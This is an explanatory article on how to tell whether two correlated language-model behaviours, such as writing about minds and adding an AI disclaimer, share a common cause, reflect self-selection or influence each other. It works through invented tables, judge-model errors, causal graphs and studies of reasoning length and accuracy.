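# Why two behaviours of a language model go together: common cause, self-selection or influence

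## Model behaviours and how their correlation is measured

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer, and given half a story, it writes the rest. Researchers count how often its outputs have certain features, such as containing a warning, agreeing with the user or mentioning being an AI. Two of these features can appear together more often than chance would predict. It is hard to tell why from the counts alone, because different causes can produce the same counts.

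### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text of $K$ tokens is therefore a product, which *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives in its standard form:

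$$p(x_1,\dots,x_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(x_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

The bar means "given". Each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written, so the first sentence of an answer is part of the input for the second, just as the user's question is.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. The model assigns each candidate token a score $z$, and the token's probability is proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature (*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the full expression). Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at $T=1$. At $T=0.5$ they have 94% and 6%, and at $T=2$ they have 67% and 33%. Near zero, the top token is almost always drawn, so repeated runs are nearly identical. At ordinary settings, the same prompt yields a different text each time.

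A rollout is one complete output for one prompt, including any written reasoning. A single rollout with a disclaimer in it shows that the model can write one, but gives very little evidence of how often it does. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, make this criticism of research on model reasoning, most of which examines one sample from a distribution over many possible texts. The remedy is to run the prompt many times. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, count this as an advantage of models over most natural systems, because an experimenter can store a model, repeat the experiment at will, and not worry that observing the model changes the result.

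The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, they adjust the parameters further, using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that a chatbot's reply is still a sampled continuation of a document, in this case a dialogue in which the Assistant speaks next.

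*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a family of models whose developers also released the training data. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of more selective material, then 50 or 100 billion more to teach them to handle long documents. Post-training had three stages: imitating example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a reward more probable. For the larger model, pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The two phases overlap in content, since the selective material already included instructions and worked reasoning. A habit in the finished model could come from any of these stages, and we can't tell which from its output alone.

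Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues trained one variant of Olmo 3 to produce a step-by-step "thinking trace" first, and another to answer directly. The model samples the trace's tokens the same way it samples the answer's, and the answer depends on the trace. Anyone counting disclaimers has to decide whether to include those in the trace.

### From text to a yes or a no

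A behaviour is a property of a model's output that someone can score, such as "contains a disclaimer". Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour more formally as a function from the prompt to some feature of the output, such as a yes/no prediction of whether the text will get stuck in a repetition loop. Under that definition, "adds a disclaimer" can assign each prompt a number, the share of its rollouts that contain a disclaimer.

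A keyword search is enough to detect some behaviours. Others can only be identified by reading the rollouts, and because few research teams can read tens of thousands of them, they often use a second model, called the judge. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used Petri in its alignment assessments since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model simulates the test scenarios and a judge scores the transcripts. Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, measures how often a single behaviour occurs across many generated scenarios. The judge in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* gives a score from 1 to 10, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no result must choose a cut-off.

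That choice matters because judges differ in how harshly they mark. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judge models mark 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The judges agreed with the human marks to a similar degree (correlations between 0.47 and 0.56), but their average marks spanned 219 points. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed by the human marks but failed under one of the harsher judges. Newer versions of the same judge moved the average by as much as 133 points. Switching judges halfway through a study can therefore create a false difference between early and late rollouts. Keeping one judge version and one cut-off throughout avoids that problem, though others remain.

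### An invented example

In an invented example, a researcher tells a model 1,000 times to write about anything it likes. The model picks minds and consciousness 400 times and other topics 600 times. The researcher also records whether each text contains a disclaimer about being an AI.

| Topic | Disclaimer | No disclaimer | Total | Share with disclaimer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minds and consciousness | 240 | 160 | 400 | 60% |
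| Something else | 120 | 480 | 600 | 20% |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 | 36% |

If topic and disclaimer were unrelated, about 36% of the texts on minds, or 144, would carry a disclaimer, but in the table 240 do.

The simplest measure is the difference between the two shares. Disclaimers appear in 60% of texts on minds and 20% of the rest, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the rollouts are treated as independent draws, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

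The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes/no variables. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two cells in the top row and $c$ and $d$ for those in the second:

$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}=\frac{240\times480-160\times120}{\sqrt{400\times600\times360\times640}}\approx0.41$$

Phi is 0 when the two behaviours are unrelated, 1 when every text has both or neither, and −1 when every text has exactly one of them. Unlike the gap, phi doesn't depend on which behaviour is used to group the texts. In the same table, 67% of texts with a disclaimer are about minds, compared with 25% of texts without one, so grouping by disclaimer gives a gap of about 42 points instead of 40. Phi is the geometric mean of the two gaps, $\sqrt{0.400\times0.417}\approx0.41$.

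Phi can also change while the gap stays the same. If the invented model chooses minds as its topic only 50 times in 1,000, and the rates remain 60% and 20%, the gap is still 40 points, but phi drops to about 0.21 simply because there are fewer texts on minds. Phi is therefore a poor guide when comparing models or prompts that differ in how often the topic comes up, and it helps to report the four counts alongside either measure.

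Neither measure shows what causes what. Someone chose to divide the table by topic, which is the only reason "60% against 20%" sounds as though the topic came first and the disclaimer followed.

### What a judge can do to the table

Everything above assumed correct labels. A judge makes mistakes of two kinds, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how they carry through to a measured rate. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real disclaimers it catches, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of disclaimer-free texts it correctly passes over. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

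$$p=(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0)$$

With both at 90%, the invented 60% becomes 58% and the 20% becomes 26%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32. This error is mild, and a researcher who knows $q_0$ and $q_1$ can undo it by solving for $\theta$. Estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ takes human labels. In one case from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled examples narrow the uncertainty interval for a single rate to less than ten points, provided the judge has scored a very large number of outputs.

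Errors that depend on the topic are worse. Texts about minds contain many sentences on what an AI can and cannot know, and a judge might mistake some of these for disclaimers. Suppose the true disclaimer rate is 30% for every topic, and the judge catches 95% of real disclaimers on every topic but wrongly flags 40% of the disclaimer-free texts about minds and 5% of the others. It will report a rate of about 57% for minds and 32% for the rest, a gap of about 25 points even though the true rates are equal.

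These numbers are also invented, but judges behave unevenly in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions and measured each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so that a useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one 1. One judge scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. For biology, a correction that assumed equal error rates for both models gave a confident answer with the wrong sign. A researcher with data like the invented table should therefore check the judge against human labels separately within each topic. Bavaresco (2025) also recommends human checks for each new task.

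A judge can also create a correlation by scoring both behaviours at once. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries for coherence, consistency and two other qualities in a single output. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, while human experts' scores for the same two qualities correlated at 0.315. The judge is a language model, so its second score depends on the first, which is already in its context. Psychologists call a similar problem in human raters the halo effect. When Sunkavalli had six of the judges score each quality of an essay in a separate call, the median excess correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the excess fell for five of the six. Some excess remained, so small correlations still warrant some caution even when the judge scores each quality separately.

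Separate calls help only if the first label stays out of the second prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave judges a wrong label that appeared to come from an earlier judgment, and 10.18% of judgments that would have been correct flipped towards it. Adding more judges and taking a vote isn't safe either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used phi to measure how far nine judge models make the same mistakes. Phi averaged 0.39 between pairs, and the panel was worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

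### Why the explanation matters

Even if the labels are sound and the 40 points in the invented table are real, the practical meaning of those points depends on what caused them.

A developer who wants fewer disclaimers could simply assign the model topics other than minds. If writing about minds causes the disclaimers, their overall rate should fall from 36% towards 20%. If some tendency of the model causes both the choice of topic and the disclaimers, that tendency may be just as active when someone else sets the topic, and the rate could stay at 36%. If both habits come from the same training documents, the developer may have to change those documents.

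Prediction has the same difficulty. Whether the model will keep writing disclaimers on a cookery website, where customers choose the subject, depends on whether disclaimers result from the topic, a tendency in the model, or a resemblance between the new prompts and the old training text. As long as the set-up stays the same, a disclaimer raises the chance that the text is about minds from 40% to 67%, whichever explanation is correct. It is useful as a clue to a lasting tendency in the model only if such a tendency exists, and a table like this one could arise without one.

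There are three possible explanations for the correlation. Something in the training may have produced both behaviours. A tendency of the model may lead it both to choose the topic and to add the disclaimer. Or one behaviour may cause the other.

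## Three explanations that fit the same numbers

Reichenbach's common cause principle gives a similar list for correlations of any kind. If two events A and B occur together more often than chance would predict, then A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the principle in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Hofer-Szabó, in *The Common Cause Principle*, quotes one of Reichenbach's examples, in which two lamps in a room suddenly go out. Two bulbs are unlikely to burn out together by chance, so people look for a blown fuse.

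### What a common cause has to do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states the conditions exactly. Write $\bar C$ for the absence of C. Then C has to satisfy

$$P(A,B\mid C)=P(A\mid C)\,P(B\mid C),\qquad P(A,B\mid\bar C)=P(A\mid\bar C)\,P(B\mid\bar C)$$

and A and B must each be more probable with C than without it. Reichenbach's term for the two equations is "screening off". For someone who already knows whether C happened, learning about A adds nothing about B.

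Another of his examples is a theatre troupe whose two leads eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad one night in ten, and each lead falls ill with probability 0.8 on a bad night and 0.1 on any other. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both leads would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but the shared food raises this to 7.3%. When both are ill, the probability that the food was bad is only 88%. So a correlation across many nights is evidence that the illnesses have a common cause in general, but it doesn't prove that they had one on any particular night.

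In the invented table of 1,000 texts, A is writing about minds and B is adding a disclaimer. Influence means that one causes the other. Self-selection and a common training cause are hard to tell apart because both explain the link between A and B by a third factor, C.

### Objections to the principle

Philosophers have proposed several counterexamples to the common cause principle. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory that makes a chemical by a genuinely random process. Each run yields the chemical with probability 0.8, and the runs that yield it, and only those, also release a pollutant. The two occur together in 80% of runs, where independence would give 64%. Neither causes the other, and their common cause, the start of the process, does not screen them off. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply works only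 if the principle is a generalisation about the actual world. If it is a claim about the concept of causation, a factory we can clearly conceive is enough to refute it.

The chance in a language model is easier to deal with. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes token-by-token sampling as a causal system with the prompt at its root. Given its direct causes, each variable in such a system is independent of everything except its effects. This is the causal Markov condition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that it implies Reichenbach's principle. So if two tokens correlate, a causal path explains the correlation.

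Behaviours are less sharply defined than tokens, and two of the counterexamples do matter for them. If darts land at random on a board with a small region A inside a larger region B, every dart in A is also in B. Landing in A therefore correlates with landing in B, and there need not be an earlier cause that screens them off. The usual reply is that the principle covers only distinct events, though nobody has found a fully general definition of "distinct". A scoring rule can also produce a correlation through overlap alone, for example if it counts the sentence "I can't know whether I am conscious" both as a disclaimer and as writing about minds.

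In the other example, from Elliott Sober, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* quotes Sober as saying that nobody feels driven to look for a common cause. The standard reply is that successive years are not independent draws from one stable distribution. Rollouts from one unchanged model are such draws, so Sober's objection doesn't apply to them. It does apply to rollouts that a researcher collects over a year of model updates, during which disclaimers and essays on minds might both become more common for unrelated reasons.

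Selection, which is missing from Reichenbach's list, can also produce a correlation. Two fair coins land independently, but their results are correlated among the tosses with at least one tail. Suppose a researcher with the invented table throws out the 480 texts that have neither behaviour because they look uninteresting. Disclaimers now appear in 60% of the texts on minds (240 of 400) and in 100% of the rest (120 of 120). The gap has gone from plus 40 points to minus 40 without any change in the model.

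The principle is also very hard to refute. Mathematicians have proved that any ordinary probability model fits inside a larger one in which every correlation has a common cause. The numbers alone therefore can never refute the claim that an unspecified disposition causes a correlation. To be testable, the claim has to specify what the disposition is, or what would switch it on and off.

### Seeing a value and setting it

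A storm is more likely when a barometer falls, because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the mercury down by hand does not change the weather. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, uses separate notation for observing a variable and setting it. $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ among the cases where $x$ happens to occur, and $P(y\mid do(x))$ is its probability when someone sets $x$ in every case. Pearl represents a causal system with one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its causes and chance. Setting a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged.

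We can't calculate the second kind of probability from the observed frequencies alone, however large the sample. In Pearl's words, "one cannot substantiate causal claims from associations alone". We also need either a causal assumption from outside the data or an experiment.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show what goes wrong when a predictor confuses the two. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can be sure that the prize is there. Someone who doesn't know where it is and opens box 1 at random has a 50% chance of finding the prize. But a model that has learned only from the expert's games, and then picks a box at random, will treat its own pick as if it were the expert's, so it will predict a prize with certainty whichever box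 it picks.

Likewise, a topic that the model chose is evidence about whatever led to the choice, unlike one that a researcher picked at random.

### Three mechanisms for one table

Let $T$ be 1 when a text is about minds, let $D$ be 1 when it has a disclaimer, and let each be 0 otherwise. The variables $U_T$, $U_D$ and $U_R$ represent independent sources of randomness in the sampling. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. The three mechanisms below are invented, like the table.

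Influence has the graph $T\rightarrow D$ and the equations

$$T=f(U_T),\qquad D=g(T,U_D).$$

The model picks minds as its topic with probability 0.4. It then adds a disclaimer with probability 0.6 if the topic is minds and 0.2 if it isn't. The probability of both behaviours is $0.4\times0.6=0.24$, or 240 texts in 1,000.

For self-selection the graph is $T\leftarrow R\rightarrow D$, where $R$ is a reflective manner of writing that the first sentence sets for the whole text:

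$$R=h(U_R),\qquad T=f(R,U_T),\qquad D=g(R,U_D).$$

Say that 40% of rollouts open reflectively. Of these, 88% go on to minds and 66% have a disclaimer. Of the others, 8% are about minds and 16% have a disclaimer. Given the opening, topic and disclaimer are independent. Then

$$P(T=1,D=1)=0.4\times0.88\times0.66+0.6\times0.08\times0.16=0.23232+0.00768=0.24.$$

The totals agree as well. Minds come up in $0.352+0.048=40\%$ of texts, and disclaimers in $0.264+0.096=36\%$. Those two totals and the 240 determine the other three cells, so the whole table is the same. In this explanation, the topic has no effect on the disclaimer. Texts on minds have more disclaimers only because 88% of them opened reflectively, compared with 8% of the others.

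If the common cause comes from training, the 1,000 requests must differ slightly in wording, because a cue that never varies can't explain why the two behaviours go together. Suppose 400 requests address the model as "an AI" and 600 don't. Pretraining stories in which people talk to an AI and it muses about consciousness have linked this cue to the topic, and example answers in post-training have separately linked it to disclaimers. If we call the cue $C$, the graph is $T\leftarrow C\rightarrow D$. The percentages are the same as before (88 and 66 with the cue, 8 and 16 without), so the joint probability is again 0.24.

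### What happens when someone else sets the topic

If the researcher assigns the topic at random, the influence explanation loses only its equation for $T$. Disclaimers still appear at rates of 60% and 20%, depending on the topic, so the gap stays at 40 points.

Under self-selection, the draw cuts the arrow from $R$ to $T$. The opening is still reflective in 40% of rollouts, whatever topic the model has to write about, so

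$$P(D=1\mid do(T=1))=0.4\times0.66+0.6\times0.16=0.36,$$

and the result for $T=0$ is identical. The gap is gone. Under a common training cause it disappears for the same reason, since the cue is in 40% of the requests for either topic.

To separate self-selection from a common training cause, the researcher has to change the hidden factor itself, for example by writing the opening sentence for the model or by removing the cue from the prompts. In both experiments, the model again chooses its own topic.

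| Experiment | Influence | Self-selection | Common training cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign the topic: disclaimers on minds / on other topics | 60% / 20% | 36% / 36% | 36% / 36% |
| Give every text a reflective opening: texts on minds / disclaimers | 40% / 36% | 88% / 66% | 40% / 36% |
| Remove the cue from every prompt: texts on minds / disclaimers | 40% / 36% | 40% / 36% | 8% / 16% |

A real experiment would give less clear-cut results than these predictions. Like the predictor in the box game, a language model makes predictions, in its case about text, and it might respond to an assigned topic as if it had chosen that topic. The gap could then remain after the topic is assigned, even though self-selection had produced it.

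A gap of zero is also compatible with the disclaimer influencing the topic. The model might write its disclaimer first and then drift towards the topic it brings up. If 36% of texts have a disclaimer, and the model goes on to write about minds in two thirds of those texts and a quarter of the rest, the joint probability is $0.36\times\tfrac23=0.24$ and the table is the same again. Assigning the topic leaves disclaimers at 36% whatever the topic. Only forcing the disclaimer in or out would reveal the effect, because 67% of texts would be about minds with the disclaimer and 25% without it.

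Recording the openings would not tell the researcher whether the topic influences the disclaimer. Under self-selection, the correlation between the two vanishes among reflective texts and among unreflective ones, but it would also vanish if the opening were a link in a chain from topic to disclaimer rather than their common cause. A model that reasons before it answers may settle on a topic first and then open in a manner that suits it, which gives the graph $T\rightarrow R\rightarrow D$. If 88% of texts on minds open reflectively and 8% of the others do, and disclaimers depend on the opening as before, every count in the three-way table of topic, opening and disclaimer matches the self-selection version. But assigning the topic now gives disclaimer rates of 60% and 20%, because the topic acts through the opening.

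Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that this problem is general. For every causal model, there is another that produces exactly the same observed frequencies but different results under intervention. More rollouts don't help, since they only make the estimates of those frequencies more precise.

An observed difference and the causal effect can even have opposite signs. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if doctors gave it to everyone, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have. Similarly, a table could show disclaimers 40 percentage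 points more often in answers about minds even if the topic itself makes disclaimers rarer.

### Whether the three are really rivals

Someone could object that a common training cause doesn't compete with the other two explanations, because it lies further back in the same causal chain. Training sets the model's parameters, so it is behind every disposition the model has and every effect of one sentence on the next.

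This is right about where the behaviours come from, but it doesn't explain the table. Training as a whole is the same for all 1,000 rollouts, and a factor that never varies can't make two behaviours go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* makes the same point about atoms. The philosopher Wesley Salmon treated Jean Perrin's case for their existence as a common-cause argument, but atoms are always present, so they can't produce a correlation in the probabilistic sense. If training had only made the model write about minds 40% of the time and, independently, add disclaimers 36% of the time, we would expect both in 144 texts by chance, instead of 240.

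A common training cause therefore has to be something narrower than "the training". Historical linguistics has a parallel. English words that begin with F often have Spanish counterparts that begin with P, as in "father" and "padre". Both languages descend from Proto-Indo-European, but the common cause is a particular consonant that only some Proto-Indo-European words began with, rather than the language as a whole. In the invented example, the cue plays this part because it is in only some of the prompts.

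The rest of the objection goes away once we separate three questions: where the link came from, what produces it now within a single rollout, and what would change if someone altered one of the behaviours. Suppose the training essays include some in which reflective writers discuss minds and admit the limits of what they know. One model might learn from them to open reflectively, which then leads to both the topic and the disclaimer. Another might learn that writing about minds leads to a disclaimer. The link has the same origin in both models, but assigning the topic would change how often disclaimers appear only in the second, where it would account for the full gap.

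So a correlation can be traced to training data and still be influence. But the topic can't cause the whole 40-point gap if the gap would vanish when someone else chose the topic. The topic may also cause only part of the gap. If the gap shrank to 15 points when a researcher assigned the topics, influence would account for those 15 points and something else for the other 25. Several common causes can also operate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some correlation will then normally remain after a researcher has accounted for only one of them.

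### One disposition or two habits

A single disposition behind both behaviours is easy to confuse with two habits that the model learned from the same data, because the graphs have the same shape and the percentages can be equal. With a single disposition, one state of the model affects both the topic and the disclaimer, whereas with two habits, the cue triggers a separate learned response for each.

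Suppose a developer retrains the self-selecting model so that only 10% of its texts open reflectively, and changes nothing else. Texts on minds fall from 40% to 16% and disclaimers from 36% to 21%, although the developer targeted neither. Now suppose a model has two habits tied to the cue, and the developer trains away the disclaimer habit. The disclaimer rate drops to 16% with or without the cue, but the model still writes about minds in 88% of its answers to prompts with the cue.

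The comparison is not fully decisive, because a developer might break the link between a single disposition and the disclaimers while leaving the disposition intact. Topic choice would then stay the same, as it would if the two behaviours were separate habits. Looking at other behaviours can help, because a reflective disposition should affect those too, perhaps through more questions to the reader or fewer flat assertions. These features should rise and fall with the first two behaviours, which there would be no reason to expect if those were separate habits.

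## Correlations between samples, between prompts and between models

A researcher can measure the correlation between topics and disclaimers across one model's rollouts on one prompt, its answers to many prompts, or the answers of many models. The possible explanations for the correlation depend on what varied in the data.

| Data | What varies | What can link two behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | The tokens drawn | Text earlier in the same rollout |
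| One model, many prompts | The prompt as well | Also anything in the prompts, including a cue that training made important |
| Many models | The weights as well | Also training data, developers' policies and release date |

### One prompt, many rollouts

Suppose a researcher runs one prompt 1,000 times with the same weights (the model's parameters) and the same settings. All the runs share the same training and any disposition stored in the weights. The internal activations from which the model computes the probabilities for its first token are also identical. The runs differ only in the tokens that the software draws.

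In the causal system that Beckers describes, each token depends on the prompt, the earlier tokens and a random number, and the random numbers are independent of each other. Write $s$ for the prompt, $W_i$ for the $i$-th token of the answer and $U_i$ for the random number behind it:

$$W_i=g(U_i,s,W_1,\dots,W_{i-1})$$

Now suppose the prompt tells the model to begin with a one-word topic, such as "Minds" or "Gardens", and that each of these words is a single token. The topic is then $W_1$. Since $s$ never changes, $W_1$ depends only on $U_1$. The rest of the answer depends on $W_1$ and on the later random numbers, so whether it contains a disclaimer is some function $D=h(W_1,U_2,\dots,U_K)$. The later random numbers are independent of $U_1$, so the topic that came up carries no information about them. Therefore

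$$P(D=1\mid W_1=w)=P\big(h(w,U_2,\dots,U_K)=1\big)=P(D=1\mid do(W_1=w)).$$

The disclaimer rate among rollouts that happened to start with "Minds" is the rate we would see if someone wrote "Minds" at the start of every answer, because the model processes the word the same way in both cases. If 60% of the "Minds" rollouts have a disclaimer and 20% of the others do, the opening word causes the whole 40-point gap, because nothing before it could have selected the topic.

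The intervention in this result is writing the word into the model's own answer. Asking for the topic in the prompt would change $s$, and the equation gives no guarantee about the effect of that change.

If the topic comes later, the same steps work for rollouts that share their earlier text. Any confounder must therefore be in that text, as the reflective opening was in the self-selection example. Two rollouts rarely share their first fifty words by chance, so to compare such rollouts, a researcher has to cut one at that point and sample new continuations.

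The order of the text also limits the direction of influence. A disclaimer in the first sentence can't be an effect of a topic word that is not sampled until the third, so it helps to record where each behaviour occurs as well as whether it does.

An opening sentence can set a text's topic and its manner at the same time. "Consciousness is hard to define" and "As an AI, I often wonder about consciousness" both open a text about minds, but the second also sets a manner and is close to a disclaimer. If a scorer labels both "minds", a difference between what follows these openings and what follows others shows that the opening sentence has an effect, but not that its topic does.

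### Causes outside the visible text

The argument assumes that the weights, prompt and settings are constant and that the researcher can see all the earlier text. Commercial services can violate any of these assumptions.

A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer. A sentence in the reasoning such as "I could discuss consciousness, but I should be careful about what I claim" might lead to both the answer's topic and its disclaimer. If the provider hides the reasoning, the confounder is still in the earlier text, but the researcher can't read it.

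A provider may also send some requests to a different model without telling the user, so the weights vary between rollouts. A chat product with memory may add notes about past conversations to the prompt, so a researcher who has spent a week asking about consciousness may be sending a different prompt from the one on the screen. Running an open-weight model on one's own machine avoids both problems. The next best option is a fixed model version with memory turned off, though the researcher must still trust the provider to apply those settings.

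Rounding is a less obvious source of variation. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition slightly changes the result. On a shared server, that order can depend on how many other users' requests are processed in the same batch, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip number and batch size, with random sampling turned off so that the software always took the most probable token. With a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was 9 percentage points for one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest, and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answer to the same problem. With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations fell to zero on that contest. Hardware can therefore change two behaviours at once, here accuracy and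 answer length, even when the prompt is the same.

This matters much less for a table of correlations when random sampling is on. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the probability of one token was 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in another. If half of the invented rollouts ran on hardware that raised the rates of both minds and disclaimers by 3 percentage points, the gap would grow by only about a tenth of a point.

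### Pooling different prompts

Suppose a researcher runs two prompts 500 times each and puts all the results in one table. On prompt A, the model writes about minds 80% of the time and adds a disclaimer 60% of the time. On prompt B, both rates are 10%. Within each prompt, the two behaviours are independent.

| | Texts on minds | With disclaimer | Other texts | With disclaimer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
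| Prompt A | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Prompt B | 50 | 5 (10%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| Pooled | 450 | 245 (54%) | 550 | 105 (19%) |

The gap is zero within each prompt but 35 percentage points in the pooled data, because most of the texts about minds came from prompt A, where disclaimers are common whatever the topic.

The law of total covariance separates the two contributions. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means, and dividing it by the variance of $T$ (1 for a text on minds, 0 otherwise) gives the gap. With $S$ for the prompt,

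$$\mathrm{Cov}(T,D)=\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(T,D\mid S)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathrm{E}[T\mid S],\mathrm{E}[D\mid S]\big).$$

The first term on the right is the average covariance within prompts, which is zero here. The second term comes from differences between prompts. For two equally common prompts, it is a quarter of the product of the two differences in rates, $\tfrac14\times0.7\times0.5=0.0875$. The variance of $T$ is $0.45\times0.55=0.2475$, and dividing the covariance by this variance gives $0.0875/0.2475\approx0.35$.

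Pooling can reverse the sign of a correlation, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose texts on minds have disclaimers less often than other texts on both prompts, at 58% against 68% on A and 1% against 11% on B. The overall rates are still 60% on A and 10% on B. When the prompts are pooled, 52% of texts on minds have disclaimers, against 21% of the others. The pooled gap is plus 30 points, although the gap on each prompt is minus 10.

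A correlation between prompts has more possible explanations than one within a prompt. Prompt A might contain a cue that training tied to both behaviours, bring out a reflective disposition, or ask for a cautious essay on the mind. Influence is also possible, because if the topic causes disclaimers, a prompt that produces more texts on minds will produce more disclaimers. But then we would also expect a gap within each prompt, with disclaimers more common in texts on minds than in the others. Calculating this gap for each prompt is an easy first test that needs only several rollouts per prompt.

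Sometimes people want to know the correlation between prompts. For example, a patient would like disclaimers to appear on the questions where the model's advice is most dangerous. For each of ten fictional eye emergencies, *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* plotted the share of answers that were potentially harmful against the share that had a disclaimer. DeepSeek R1 showed almost no linear correlation between the two, so its disclaimers were little use as a warning sign, whatever the cause.

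### Reasoning length and correctness

Researchers have studied this problem closely using two other behaviours, the length of a model's reasoning and whether its answer is right. Longer reasoning tends to go with wrong answers. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten answers per question from two small reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. Across questions, the correlations between length and accuracy ranged from −0.16 to −0.72. On the harder set, MATH, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000.

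Question difficulty is an obvious confounder, since harder questions need more steps and lead to more mistakes. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from each of four models and sorted the questions into thirds by how often the model got them right. On contest mathematics, one model, LN-Super-49B, averaged 5,700 tokens on the easiest third and 16,600 on the hardest.

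Length still matters among answers to the same question, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation. When Hassid and colleagues picked the shortest of that model's answers to each question, 63.4% were right, compared with 28.9% when they picked the longest. To remove the differences between questions, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, sampled 16 answers per question from ten models, subtracted each question's average length and average accuracy, and correlated what was left. Shorter answers were still more accurate for most of the models, with the clearest results on harder mathematics questions.

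Difficulty explains part of the correlation, and something that varies between answers to the same question explains the rest. If the argument about tokens is right, that something has to be in the text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *Re²*, using 128 answers per problem. They again found that longer answers were less accurate, and when they read individual cases, they traced the extra length to early mistakes, such as a wrong approach. They then cut wrong answers short and had the model continue from the cut. For most of the wrong answers, continuing from the first 20% gave a substantially lower success rate than starting afresh. An early mistake appears to make an answer both longer and more likely to be wrong, so it is a confounder of the kind the argument predicts.

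Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to hold the model's choice of plan constant. From each model's own samples, they paired a short and a long answer to the same question that followed the same plan, with the long one at least one and a half times the length of the short one. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 in the ordinary samples, but the link fell to about zero in the matched pairs. Across 13 reasoning models on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the longer answers were half a percentage point less accurate (with an uncertainty interval from roughly zero to one point). The exception on that set was a family of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, whose longer answers were 1.9 points *more* accurate. In that family, the long answers that did better than their short counterparts contained more checking of earlier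 steps, while elaboration alone made no difference.

Together, these results make it unlikely that length itself does much harm. Their main weakness is that a judge has to infer the plan from the text. If the judge matched answers badly, the results could hide a real effect of length.

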